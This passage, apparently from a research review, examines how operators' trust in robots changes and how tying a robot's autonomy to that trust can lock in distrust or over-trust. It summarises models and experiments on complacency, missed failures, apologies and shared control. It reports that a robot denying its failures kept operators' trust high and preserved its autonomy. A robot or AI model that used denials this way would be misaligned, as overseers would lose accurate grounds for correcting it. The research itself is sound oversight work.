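Lock-in can also happen from the first day. Suppose a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time, its new operator trusts it at 0.5 and the threshold for acting is 0.6. The robot never acts, so the operator's trust stays at 0.5.

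Giving the robot a small share of the work regardless of trust, say one task in ten, would solve the problem. Average trust reaches 0.586 after two of these tasks and 0.622 after three, so the robot passes the threshold after about 30 tasks in total. These trials cause no extra failures here because the robot is better than the operator. If its capability were 0.5, each trial would cause 0.4 extra failures on average, or 0.04 per task the team did, for as long as the trials continued. Using only safe or easy tasks would reduce the harm, but the operator might learn little about how the robot handles hard ones.

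A proportional gate, in which the robot's share of the work equals the operator's trust, is less prone to lock-in because it gives the robot some work unless trust is zero. But it slows learning. An operator whose trust starts at 0.2 would need to see the same robot do eight tasks to reach 0.6. If the robot's share of tasks kept pace with trust, it would take about 22 tasks in total for the robot to do those eight.

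Bad luck can also lock a robot out under an all-or-nothing gate. Suppose a robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time, its operator trusts it at 0.7, and the operator would succeed only half the time, so the robot should do the work. Two failures in a row, which have a 9 per cent chance, would lower trust to 0.567. The robot would then stop acting, and the operator would get no new evidence to correct the error. A lucky run raises trust only temporarily, because the robot continues to act and later failures bring trust back down.

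The gate amplifies distrust to the extent that it prevents experiments operators would otherwise have made. Operators who set the robot's autonomy level themselves can try out a robot they doubt, and if they did so on one task in ten, their trust would recover as quickly as with the scheduled trials. An operator who never experimented would stay just as wrong without a gate.

### How over-trust can hide failures

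Feedback cannot lock in over-trust in the same way, because a trusted robot acts often and its failures are visible. Over-trust can still lock in if the operator stops noticing those failures.

Suppose a robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Its operator notices every failure while their trust is below 0.8, but above that level they relax and mistake 60 per cent of failures for successes. At high trust, the operator therefore notices failures in only 12 per cent of tasks (40 per cent of the 30 per cent that fail), and the robot appears to succeed 88 per cent of the time. With the same robot and the same habits, an operator whose trust starts above 0.8 settles at 0.88 on average, while one whose trust starts below 0.8 settles at 0.70.

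Fixed checks can remove the higher resting point. Suppose the operator has to inspect the robot's work often enough to miss only 20 per cent of its failures at high trust. The robot then appears to succeed 76 per cent of the time, so trust that starts above 0.8 drifts down past that level. The operator then notices every failure, and trust settles at 0.70. In this example, the checks only work if the operator misses less than a third of failures. If they cut the missed share only from 60 to 40 per cent, trust would settle at 0.82 and the operator would stay relaxed.

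These are averages, and individual results can move an operator out of the trap. With *k* at 0.1, a single noticed failure lowers trust from 0.88 to 0.79, so a real operator would probably move back and forth between the two levels. With *k* at 0.01, the same drop would take ten noticed failures in a row. Operators whose trust changes slowly, such as those with long experience of a machine, are therefore the most likely to be trapped.

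Even when an operator misses failures, trust can settle at the same level from any starting point. If the operator missed 60 per cent of failures whatever their level of trust, it would settle at 0.88. In general, if the operator misses a fixed share *m* of failures, trust settles at *c* + *m* × (1 − *c*), which is too high by *m* × (1 − *c*). Two resting points appear only if the operator's attention falls steeply enough as trust rises.

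When there are two resting points, trust can also depend on whether capability has been rising or falling, a delayed response that Lee and See call hysteresis. Suppose the same operator's robot starts out succeeding 95 per cent of the time and slowly deteriorates. The operator misses many of the failures, so their trust stays above 0.8 until capability falls below 0.5. Then they start paying attention, and trust drops to match capability. If the robot slowly improves again, they notice every failure, and trust matches capability until both pass 0.8. When capability is 0.6, their trust is 0.84 on the way down and 0.60 on the way up.

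The gate contributes less to this than to the lock-in of distrust, because the operator relaxes out of trust in the robot and would do the same if its autonomy were fixed at a high level. The gate adds to the problem if higher autonomy itself hides failures. For example, a robot at low autonomy might ask for approval before each action, so that the operator saw every mistake, while a robot at high autonomy might report only at the end of a shift. Fixing autonomy at a low level would then leave only the resting point at 0.70, but a gate would give a trusting operator fewer chances to discover that they were wrong.

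### Conditions for correction and lock-in

The examples are all cases of one formula. Let *q* be the share of tasks on which the robot acts and the operator learns how it did, and let *s* be the robot's success rate as it appears to the operator. On average, trust changes with each task by:

*k* × *q* × (*s* − *T*)

Trust stops changing when *q* is zero or when *s* equals *T*. The loop corrects errors if *q* is above zero at every level of trust and *s* is close to the robot's real capability. Distrust locks in if *q* is zero over some range of trust, as it is below the threshold of an all-or-nothing gate. Over-trust locks in if the operator watches less as trust grows, so that *s* rises with trust until it equals *T* at a level above the robot's real capability.

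This is why the remedies differ. A guaranteed minimum of work keeps *q* above zero for a distrusted robot, but would not help if the operator does not look at the results. Compulsory checks bring *s* closer to capability for a trusted robot, but would not help a robot that never acts. Neither remedy does much to reduce the lag, which depends mainly on *k* and on how fast capability changes. In the example of the clear and smoky rooms, *q* is 1 and *s* equals capability throughout, yet the gate does worse than chance.

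### Gao and Lee's model of reliance

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a computer model of the whole loop. In decision field theory, a psychological theory of choice, a person's preference for one option over another builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of choices, each of which affects what the person learns before the next. At each step, their simulated operator goes through four stages.

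1. The operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is. If they can see it working, the belief moves part of the way towards its real capability, and it moves further if the display is clear. If they can't see it working, the belief drifts back towards what they thought at the start. They update a belief about their own skill in the same way.
2. Trust moves a fraction *s* of the way towards the belief about the automation, with some random variation. Self-confidence moves towards the belief about their own skill. (This *s* is a different quantity from the apparent success rate above.)
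3. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. The operator switches to automation if this preference rises above a threshold and to manual control if it falls below the same threshold with a minus sign. In between, they carry on with whatever they were doing.

The choice then decides what the operator can observe at the next step, which closes the loop.

The threshold in the last stage is another source of hysteresis. Gao and Lee set it at 0.27. An operator whose self-confidence stayed at 0.6 would abandon the automation when their trust fell below 0.33 and return to it only when their trust rose above 0.87. At a trust of 0.6, one such operator could be using the automation while another worked by hand, depending only on what each had done before. The gap also prevents the repeated switching that small fluctuations can cause when a gate compares trust with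 self-confidence directly.

To test the model, Gao and Lee used data from an earlier experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. Faults of increasing size affected first one kind of control and then the other. Some participants heard sounds that conveyed the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared the share of time they spent in each kind of control with that of the real participants. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

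This good fit supports some parts of the model better than others. The evidence for a threshold is strong. Participants spent nearly all of each trial in one mode or the other, and removing the threshold cut the fit from 79 to 6 per cent in the condition that Gao and Lee used to explore their settings. The evidence for slow-moving trust is much weaker. The fit in that condition was 79 per cent with *s* at 0.5, a value that Gao and Lee took from earlier work, and 77 per cent with *s* at 1, where trust follows belief immediately. It fell to 38 per cent with *s* at 0, where new evidence has no effect on trust. The data therefore show that people respond to changes in capability, but they do not show that trust lags behind belief. Gao and Lee chose several of the other settings by searching for values that fitted well, and they say that the model needs testing on a wider range of tasks.

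They also used the model to simulate a situation that resembles the clogged sensor. The automation performed better than manual control at first, became worse when it developed faults, and then recovered. In one version, operators could always see how well the automation would perform, and in the other they could see this only while using it. The results were the same until the faults ended. Both groups then kept using manual control for a while, but those who could always see the automation's performance went back to it sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why people returned promptly to repaired automation in some experiments, while in Lee and Moray's experiment trust in an automatic pump never fully recovered.

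The data from the pasteurisation plant do not test this prediction. Every trial began under automatic control, so participants always had a chance to see how the automation was doing, even when they did not trust it. Gao and Lee also treated its capability as visible throughout.

The slow recovery also depends on Gao and Lee's assumption about operators who get no evidence about the automation. In their simulation, while an operator works by hand, their belief moves about 2 per cent of the way back to its starting level at each step. An operator who started out optimistic about the automation will therefore become more optimistic again, and random variation in trust may also lead them to return to using it. In the simple equation, trust does not change without evidence, so the lock-in is permanent. Which model is more accurate depends on whether people's doubts about a machine fade when they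 stop using it.

### Models that leave out the loop

Later researchers have mostly built models to predict the trust people will report after each task. These models can be accurate, but they often leave out the link between trust and what people see.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with two totals, one for good experiences and one for bad. Trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. Each success adds a fixed amount to the good total, and each failure adds a fixed amount to the bad one. The starting totals and the two amounts vary from person to person. With totals of 80 and 20, trust is 0.8, and a success that adds 10 to the good total raises it to 0.82. With totals of 800 and 200, the same success raises it only to 0.802, so each new experience changes trust less as the totals grow.

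If the robot succeeds with probability *r*, a success is worth *w*ₛ and a failure is worth *w*_f, trust eventually settles at:

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

The starting totals do not appear in the formula, so first impressions stop mattering. But trust settles at the robot's actual reliability only if successes and failures have equal weight. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, trust in a robot that is 90 per cent reliable would settle at 0.78, so distrust can persist even when the person sees everything the robot does.

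Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector on the drones was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from that person's earlier ratings and the other participants' data. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. Guo and Yang had modified the other two models to use only the robot's performance, although Optimo was designed to use people's behaviour as well.

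Guo and Yang assume that the person learns every result immediately and that the robot's reliability never changes. Neither kind of lock-in can arise in their model because the person gets reliable feedback on every task.

The assumption of constant reliability also affects the lag. Suppose that an operator with no earlier experience, who weighs successes and failures equally, has seen a robot succeed at 95 of 100 tasks when its capability drops to 0.5. Under a gate with a threshold of 0.6, the robot would go on acting alone for about 350 tasks, compared with 15 in the simple equation. If the operator gave each success a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50, it would act alone for 56 tasks. Guo and Yang's model fits a situation in which people learn about a machine that stays the same, and they list constant ability among its limitations. Applying it to a robot whose sensors wear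 out would require a way to reduce the weight of old experience.

The model predicted some of Guo and Yang's participants badly. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones did. A gate tied to those four people's ratings would have held the drones back for the whole session. Extra trial tasks would not have helped, because these people had already seen how the drones performed.

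For many other people, though, experience does raise low trust. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of vehicle automation, some participants started with low trust and gradually gained more as the automation kept working well. Because it kept operating regardless of their trust, they got evidence that a trust gate might have withheld. Starting levels of trust varied widely across participants, and the researchers concluded that a single model might not suit everyone.

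Other recent models respond to evidence more flexibly. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* uses a model that switches between several simple equations, each with its own rate of change, so that good and bad performance can affect the same supervisor's trust differently. But this model, too, responds to the system's performance whether or not the supervisor notices it.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* comes closer to modeling the full loop, because it estimates both how trust changes and how trust affects the choice to send the robot out alone. The researchers also varied what the robot told people after it failed. Long explanations were best at repairing trust, while denying the failure was best at keeping trust from falling. If people believed the denials, the robot's apparent success rate would exceed its real capability, as it does when an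 inattentive operator misses failures. Under a trust gate, the robot would then keep its autonomy.

### A simulation of whole teams

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five people and five robots doing a stream of tasks. In this agent-based simulation, each person and robot followed its own rules. People's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose when they saw robots succeed and fell when they saw robots fail. Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times, and each run represented about 33 hours of work.

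Kalluri's results seem to show both under-trust and over-trust locking in. In one scenario, people started with trust of 20 in robots that were 90 per cent reliable, and ended with an average trust of 38. In another, they started with trust of 70 in robots that were 40 per cent reliable and ended at 73, which Kalluri describes as a dangerous case of over-trust that persisted despite repeated failures. In a baseline scenario, they started at 50 with robots that were 70 per cent reliable, and ended at 59. Final trust was therefore lowest in the most reliable robots and highest in the least reliable.

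Kalluri changed several other settings along with starting trust, so the comparison does not show that starting trust caused these differences. The reliable robots were also more open about what they were doing and communicated more often, and the unreliable ones had more autonomy. In separate runs that varied one setting at a time, more reliable robots earned more trust, with a correlation of 0.59. A clean test of lock-in would give people different starting levels of trust in identical robots and measure whether the gap closed.

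The unreliable robots also gained trust, even though only a third of tasks in that scenario succeeded and Kalluri had set failures to have 1.5 times the effect of successes. In total, people lost only about 55 per cent as much trust as they gained. Task results alone are unlikely to explain this. The robots' status updates to people nearby may have contributed. In the runs that varied one setting at a time, how often robots communicated had a substantial effect on trust but almost none on whether tasks succeeded. If the updates did raise trust in failing robots, the over-trust came from a rule that Kalluri wrote into the simulation, and experiments would be needed to test whether real operators respond the same way.

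Kalluri compared the simulation with a large review of trust experiments. The simulation ranked the influences on trust in roughly the same order as the review, but the strength of the relationship fell within the expected range for only four of eight factors. In the review, failures reduced trust by an estimated one and a half times as much as successes built it, but total losses of trust in the simulation averaged only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri argues that this shows a limit of the review's finding, because failures can be too rare to outweigh successes even if each one counts for more. That reasoning is sound for reliable robots but weaker for the scenario in which most tasks failed.

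The simulation also has no trust gate. Kalluri fixed the robots' autonomy at 30, 70 or 90 per cent in each scenario, regardless of how people's trust changed.

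## Laboratory experiments on trust after failures, on monitoring and on autonomy

In the models so far, trust follows a machine's results, and people watch a machine less as they come to trust it. The case against gating also rests on the assumption that a machine's autonomy affects what operators learn about it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and engineers have tested these assumptions with simulated factories, decision aids, automated cars and a few real robots. In the experiments below, either the researchers or the participants decided how much the machine did, so the experiments test parts of the loop but not a trust gate.

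### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992, Lee and Moray ran an early experiment that recorded trust trial by trial, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, rating their trust after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. Lee and Moray's 1994 follow-up produced the time-series equation for reliance mentioned earlier. That equation describes what operators did, so it gives little information about how fast their trust changed.

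Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation, Part II*, used a similar simulated plant and found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. This counts against the argument that trust is usually too coarse for autonomy to follow, because operators did not distrust the whole plant over one bad pump. But a robot's navigation and victim detection are functions of a single machine, so distrust of one may spread to the other.

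Yang and colleagues followed trust more closely, with 75 people and more frequent failures. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 later trials, they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, read a recommendation from a decision aid and chose again. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The screen then showed whether the final choice was correct, and participants rated their trust, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Roughly three successes made up for one failure.

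The size of each change in trust also depended on participants' own answers. Among participants whose first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to correct a wrong first answer, and by 1.2 when they already had the right answer.

If a robot's autonomy depends on its operator's trust, and operators forgive the mistakes they catch, a robot under a careful operator will keep more autonomy than an equally unreliable robot whose mistakes get through. The careful operator's trust will then be too high on the day they are too busy to check. Participants' trust rose most when the aid succeeded where they had failed. This pattern is more useful for setting autonomy, because the best division of work depends on how the robot compares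 with the operator.

Part of the three-to-one ratio follows from the simple equation for changing trust, because an operator whose trust is 71 out of 100 has 71 points to lose and only 29 to gain. Participants' trust at the end of the experiment averaged about 71 across the three groups. With *k* at 0.06, the equation lowers trust of 71 by 4.3 points after a failure and raises it by 1.7 after a success. These figures are close to the measured ones, although the equation uses the same *k* for successes and failures.

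The equation also predicts that people with lower trust will lose less after a failure and gain more after a success. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind between their groups, whose average final trust ranged from 57 to 82. This suggests people may react more strongly to failures after all, but with about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. A single loss-to-gain ratio, such as the 1.5 that Kalluri took from a review of experiments, therefore means little without the trust level at which researchers measured it.

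Trust drops in large steps when a machine starts to fail and climbs back in small ones after it is repaired, so it does not simply lag behind capability, whatever causes the asymmetry. A gate would therefore tend to cut a robot's autonomy faster than it restored it. This is the safer pattern if failures have serious consequences, as they do on the hard tasks in the search example. If the robot is usually better than its operator, the slow recovery wastes its ability.

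Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found the same asymmetry when failures were rare. They tracked trust in a fault-diagnosis aid over 20 successes and one or two failures, and trust fell sharply after the failures.

Frequent feedback can still bring people's trust roughly into line with an aid's reliability. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, average final trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. A trust rating is not a probability, so these figures don't show whether participants trusted the aid too little. But participants ranked the aids correctly without knowing their reliability, and the differences in trust were about as large as the differences in accuracy. They received evidence on every trial, whatever they thought of the aid.

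The timing of failures matters too. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, measured trust repeatedly while people worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. Early drops lowered trust, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not reveal the loss. Trust also showed inertia. When the robot displayed how confident it was, people changed how they divided control with it without a matching change in trust. A gate that responded only to trust would not respond to that adjustment.

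### How long first impressions last

Trust can also be wrong before the operator has any experience of the machine. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) created such errors on purpose by showing 42 students ten videos of an automated car facing hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half the students saw the car succeed every time, which was meant to produce over-trust, and half saw it fail every time.

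Everyone then watched 20 more videos in which the car succeeded at about 95, 80 or 70 per cent of the hazards. Each student saw all three levels in separate sessions. Every video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. They then saw what the car did, could change their decision, and answered six questions about trust on a seven-point scale.

The students' ratings changed quickly. In the sessions with the 70 per cent car, those who had seen only failures went from an average rating of 1.6 to 3.3 at the start of the new videos, while those who had seen only successes went from 5.5 to 4.3. The distrustful students' ratings settled after about four videos and the trusting students' after about two, though these counts are approximate because the plotted ratings are averages over neighbouring videos. After that, the overall ratings depended on the car's accuracy,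 with no significant effect from the first ten videos. Only two of the six questions still separated the groups, and one of those asked directly whether the student trusted the automation.

Their decisions changed much less. Students who had first seen only successes agreed with the car more often and changed their decisions less often, and the car's accuracy made no significant difference to either measure. A gate based on questionnaires would soon have given both groups similar autonomy, while one based on take-over decisions would have kept treating them differently, although they were watching the same car.

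That contrast calls for caution because the car usually succeeded, so anyone who seldom wanted to take over would agree with it often. The students were watching videos with nothing at stake, and the car failed only in bad weather, which may have hinted at when it would fail. They also saw the outcome of every video regardless of their decision. The experiment shows that people correct an induced error, at least in what they report, when they keep receiving evidence. It does not test what happens when distrust stops them from receiving it.

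Other experiments found longer-lasting effects. Ayoub and colleagues describe one by Schwarz and others, in which drivers who got no takeover requests on their first automated drive did not lower their trust after getting some on the second. In the study cited by Lee and See, people made the opposite error and went on distrusting automation that had been unreliable at first.

A drop in trust need not last, however. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and others in which a first request to take over strongly lowered drivers' trust, which then rose between the first request and the eighth. In driving simulators, trust can return to its previous level soon after a harmless malfunction if the car then drives without faults. Telling drivers in advance why the car might stop can prevent a noticeable drop in trust.

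Distrust therefore seems to last longest when the early evidence was bad and people can avoid the machine. An all-or-nothing gate would make every distrustful operator avoid it.

### Whether operators stop watching

The lock-in of over-trust depends on operators watching a machine less as they come to trust it, and Muir and Moray found that they did. Ayoub and colleagues cite a similar result from driving, where people with higher trust checked on the car less often while busy with something else.

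Watching less matters only if it makes operators miss failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, using a simplified flight simulation. People did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the engine gauges for faults, and they had to notice when the system missed one. They overlooked many of the system's failures, especially when its reliability stayed constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures well. Missed failures therefore came from constant reliability combined with divided attention, and a rescuer who directs several robots is likely to face both.

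Busy people may look less often at a reliable machine whatever they feel about it, so these results do not prove that trust causes the missed failures. In one study, people rated as more complacent detected more failures than those rated as less complacent (53.4 per cent against 18.7 per cent). An attitude questionnaire may therefore poorly predict who is paying attention, and a controller that relied on one could take autonomy away from a robot whose operator was watching it well.

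Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, found that participants who did the automated task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the experiment later detected more of the automation's failures. A trust gate would tend to give the least manual control to the operators who need it most, those whose high trust keeps the robot's autonomy high.

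People can check a decision aid's advice but may not bother. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies of a simulated life-support system, in which an aid diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who followed it had not looked up the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip these checks. People therefore learn to check partly by seeing failures, so brief practice with a robot that sometimes fails may train an operator better than a long run of successes.

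The argument against tying autonomy to trust also assumes that autonomy hides failures. Manzey and colleagues tested something close to this in their first experiment, in which 56 engineering students supervised a version of the same life-support system in a simulated space capsule. Some students had no aid, while others had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions required, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. All the students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings for ten seconds at a time.

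More automation improved the students' performance and reduced their workload. The students neglected checks and followed wrong advice to a similar extent with all three aids, although the researchers had expected those with the most automated aid to do both more often. When the aids broke down, the students who had used the most automated one were worse at taking over the work by hand.

Other experiments had different results, in both directions. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. One version of the aid identified the problem, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either version than with no aid when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong, but wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response. Rovira and others found much the same in an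 experiment on military command decisions.

Lorenz and others found the reverse with an aid that acted unless the operator vetoed it. People who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions, and they coped better when the aid failed completely. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice affected the results, so Manzey and colleagues treat this comparison with caution.

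It is therefore uncertain whether higher autonomy in itself makes operators check less, as stated in step four of the argument against following trust. A robot that acts after a delay unless the operator vetoes the action may get more scrutiny than one that only advises. These experiments also kept each person at a single level of automation, so they do not show what operators would do if the level rose because they trusted the robot.

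Manzey and colleagues concluded from their second experiment that some people follow bad advice because they do not look at the contradicting information, some because they see it but discount it, and some because they look at it without taking it in. Compulsory checks that make an operator open the right readings would help only the first group. In the earlier models, the robot's apparent success rate would stay above its real one for the other two.

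### Whether autonomy itself raises trust

If operators trusted a robot more just because it had more autonomy, tying its autonomy to their trust could create a spiral in which each kept raising the other. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, tested whether autonomy raises trust with 24 people who steered a robotic arm in the next room. Participants used a hand controller to follow a curving path on a screen for ten seconds at a time while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard.

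The arm's motion was a blend of the participant's commands and those of an automatic controller that followed the path very accurately:

command sent to the arm = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × participant's command

The robot's autonomy level, γ, can be set from 0 to 1. Participants knew that the level might change between rounds but not what it was, and they rated their trust in the robot after each round. Trust was clearly higher at γ = 0.8 than at γ = 0.2, although participants had much less control at 0.8.

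This result does not show that autonomy by itself raises trust, because performance improved at the same time. The average distance between the arm and the path fell from 2.16 centimetres at low autonomy to 0.83 centimetres at high autonomy, and people who followed the path more accurately also tended to trust the robot more. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more comfortable with better performance. An experiment with an inaccurate automatic controller would separate the two explanations. If trust still rose with autonomy while the arm strayed further from the path, autonomy would be raising trust without good reason.

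In the experiment, participants rated the robot lower at low autonomy, even though the automatic controller was equally accurate in both conditions and most of the error on the screen at low autonomy came from their own steering. They saw only the blended motion, so they could not tell how well the robot would have done alone. A proportional gate would create the same situation for a capable robot with a distrustful operator. The robot's small share of the control would hide its ability, and the operator might blame it for errors that were mostly their own.

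The hospital experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* can be used to estimate the effect of withholding autonomy over many trials. For each of 60 deliveries, participants chose whether to send a robot on its own or steer it by hand. On its own, the robot succeeded three-quarters of the time, whether the delivery was simple or complicated. Using data from 16 people, the researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low and has some probability of changing from one delivery to the next.

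In the fitted model, people with high trust sent the robot out alone on every simple delivery and on 91 per cent of complicated ones. People with low trust still sent it out about half the time. A success had a 0.21 chance of restoring high trust, while steering by hand never restored it. On a simple delivery, a distrustful participant's chance of regaining high trust was 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or about 8 per cent, so recovery would take about 12 deliveries on average. An all-or-nothing gate that forced these people to steer by hand would remove that chance. Since the model estimates a 94 per cent chance that a participant began with low trust, the gate would have kept nearly everyone on manual control from the start.

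This is how lock-in happens, and free choice would have prevented it. The estimate is rough, however. The model infers trust from people's choices, so its finding that trust stays low after manual control may partly reflect a tendency to keep steering by hand. Its probabilities of exactly zero are also unlikely to be exact, since they come from 16 people's data.

Low trust was also justified in this experiment. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 by steering it themselves. Sending the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100, or 12.5 points on average, which was 17.5 fewer than steering by hand. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to be worth sending. Judged by points alone, participants with high trust were misusing the robot, and a gate that kept distrustful people on manual control would have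 raised their scores. Such a gate locks operators into low trust whether or not the low trust is justified.

### Whether apologies and explanations restore trust too fast

After a failure, a robot can try to win back its operator's trust before it has done anything to earn it. In the delivery experiment, the robot gave one of four messages after each failed delivery: a short explanation (for example, mixed-up room numbers), a long explanation (for example, that staff had cleaned a dirty camera lens), an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that the failure was its fault. The table gives the fitted probabilities.

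| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |

The robot's chance of success was 0.75 throughout, so its capability doesn't explain the differences between the messages. For people with low trust, a failure followed by a long explanation raised trust about half as much as a success did. This is partly because the model has no level below low trust, so a failure could not reduce a distrustful person's trust further.

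The long explanations would have justified more trust if they had been true, since cleaning a robot's lens should make it more reliable. But the robot did not become more reliable in the experiment, so each message that kept or restored high trust encouraged participants to use a robot that lost them points.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of an apology with a real four-legged robot. Thirty students built a small wall of foam bricks. In one task the robot fetched bricks for them, and in the other it went to a store and counted how many were left. Each task had a scripted success and a scripted failure. After a success, the robot showed a happy face and gave a brief confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-question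 trust scale, scored out of 100, after each event.

In the fetching task, average trust rose from 65.3 before any contact with the robot to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The apology therefore restored 44 per cent of the lost trust. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8 after the apology, a recovery of 38 per cent of the loss. The robot did no work between the failure and the apology, so participants had no new evidence of its ability. The apology after the failed fetch still raised trust by 8.6 points, about three quarters of the 11.2-point rise after the successful fetch. Under the rule *a* = *T*, the apology alone would raise the robot's autonomy from 0.57 to 0.66.

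Every group in the experiment received an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, for example because people's first reaction to the failure faded. The scores also don't show how much trust the robot deserved after one success and one failure. The apology also had limits, since 90 per cent of participants would have given the robot another similar task after one failure but only 63 per cent after two.

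After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of how friendly, supportive and communicative the robot was returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had fallen to the low 50s after the failure, recovered only to the low 60s. Participants largely separated their liking for the robot from their judgement of its competence. A controller that averaged all 14 answers on the trust scale into one figure would give the robot more autonomy for being pleasant. One that used only the competence questions would raise its autonomy by less.

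Participants also reacted differently to the apology. Among the five with the least favourable attitudes to robots, average trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather have immediate action than regret. Groups of five are too small to support a general conclusion, but the reaction suggests the same message can raise one operator's trust and lower another's. A gate would then give the same robot different levels of autonomy depending on its operator.

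For counting tasks, Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot show the worker an annotated photograph and let them verify its answer with one click. Any recovery in trust would then depend on whether the count was right.

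## Experiments with robots that adjust their autonomy to trust

Several research groups have built controllers that set a robot's autonomy using a quantity they call trust, and some have tried them on volunteers. These trials come closer than the laboratory experiments to testing the case against trust-gated autonomy, but only where "trust" means the operator's attitude. Some of the controllers set autonomy by performance instead, so their trials don't test what happens when a robot follows the operator's attitude.

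### Controllers that compute trust from performance

Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, studied robots that can work under manual or autonomous control. Their controller computes separate figures for trust in the robot and the operator's self-confidence from objective measures of how the person and the robot are working together, then uses both to choose the mode.

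In experiments, Saeidi and Wang found that the scheme could reproduce the pattern of people's own choices between the modes. But a controller that copies people's choices also copies their mistakes. Saeidi and Wang also developed a way to correct the pattern using model predictive control, in which a controller predicts several steps ahead, picks the best course, takes the first step and then predicts again. This is meant to lead the operator gradually towards a better division of the work. They showed this only in simulation, so real operators may not adapt as the simulated ones did.

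Wang's 2017 slides, *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the problem the critics raise: when a person is the main decision-maker, improper trust leads to a disproportionate allocation of autonomy, which lowers performance and raises workload. Wang proposes giving the operator automated decision aids that use objective, computed measures of trust. The slides distinguish subjective trust from objective trust, which Wang also calls trustworthiness.

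Wang therefore agrees with the critics that operators' trust is an unreliable guide to how much a robot should do. The remedy replaces the operators' attitude with a measurement that is still called "trust", which makes these controllers closer to performance gates.

### Blending manual and automatic control

Switching between two modes is abrupt, and later designs mix the operator's commands with the robot's. Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017), in *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, tested a system for driving a robot remotely with a hand controller that pushes back against the operator's hand. The system computes the operator's trust in the robot and uses it to scale the manual and autonomous commands. It also computes the robot's "trust" in the operator and uses that to scale the force on the hand controller, which changes how hard the operator has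 to work.

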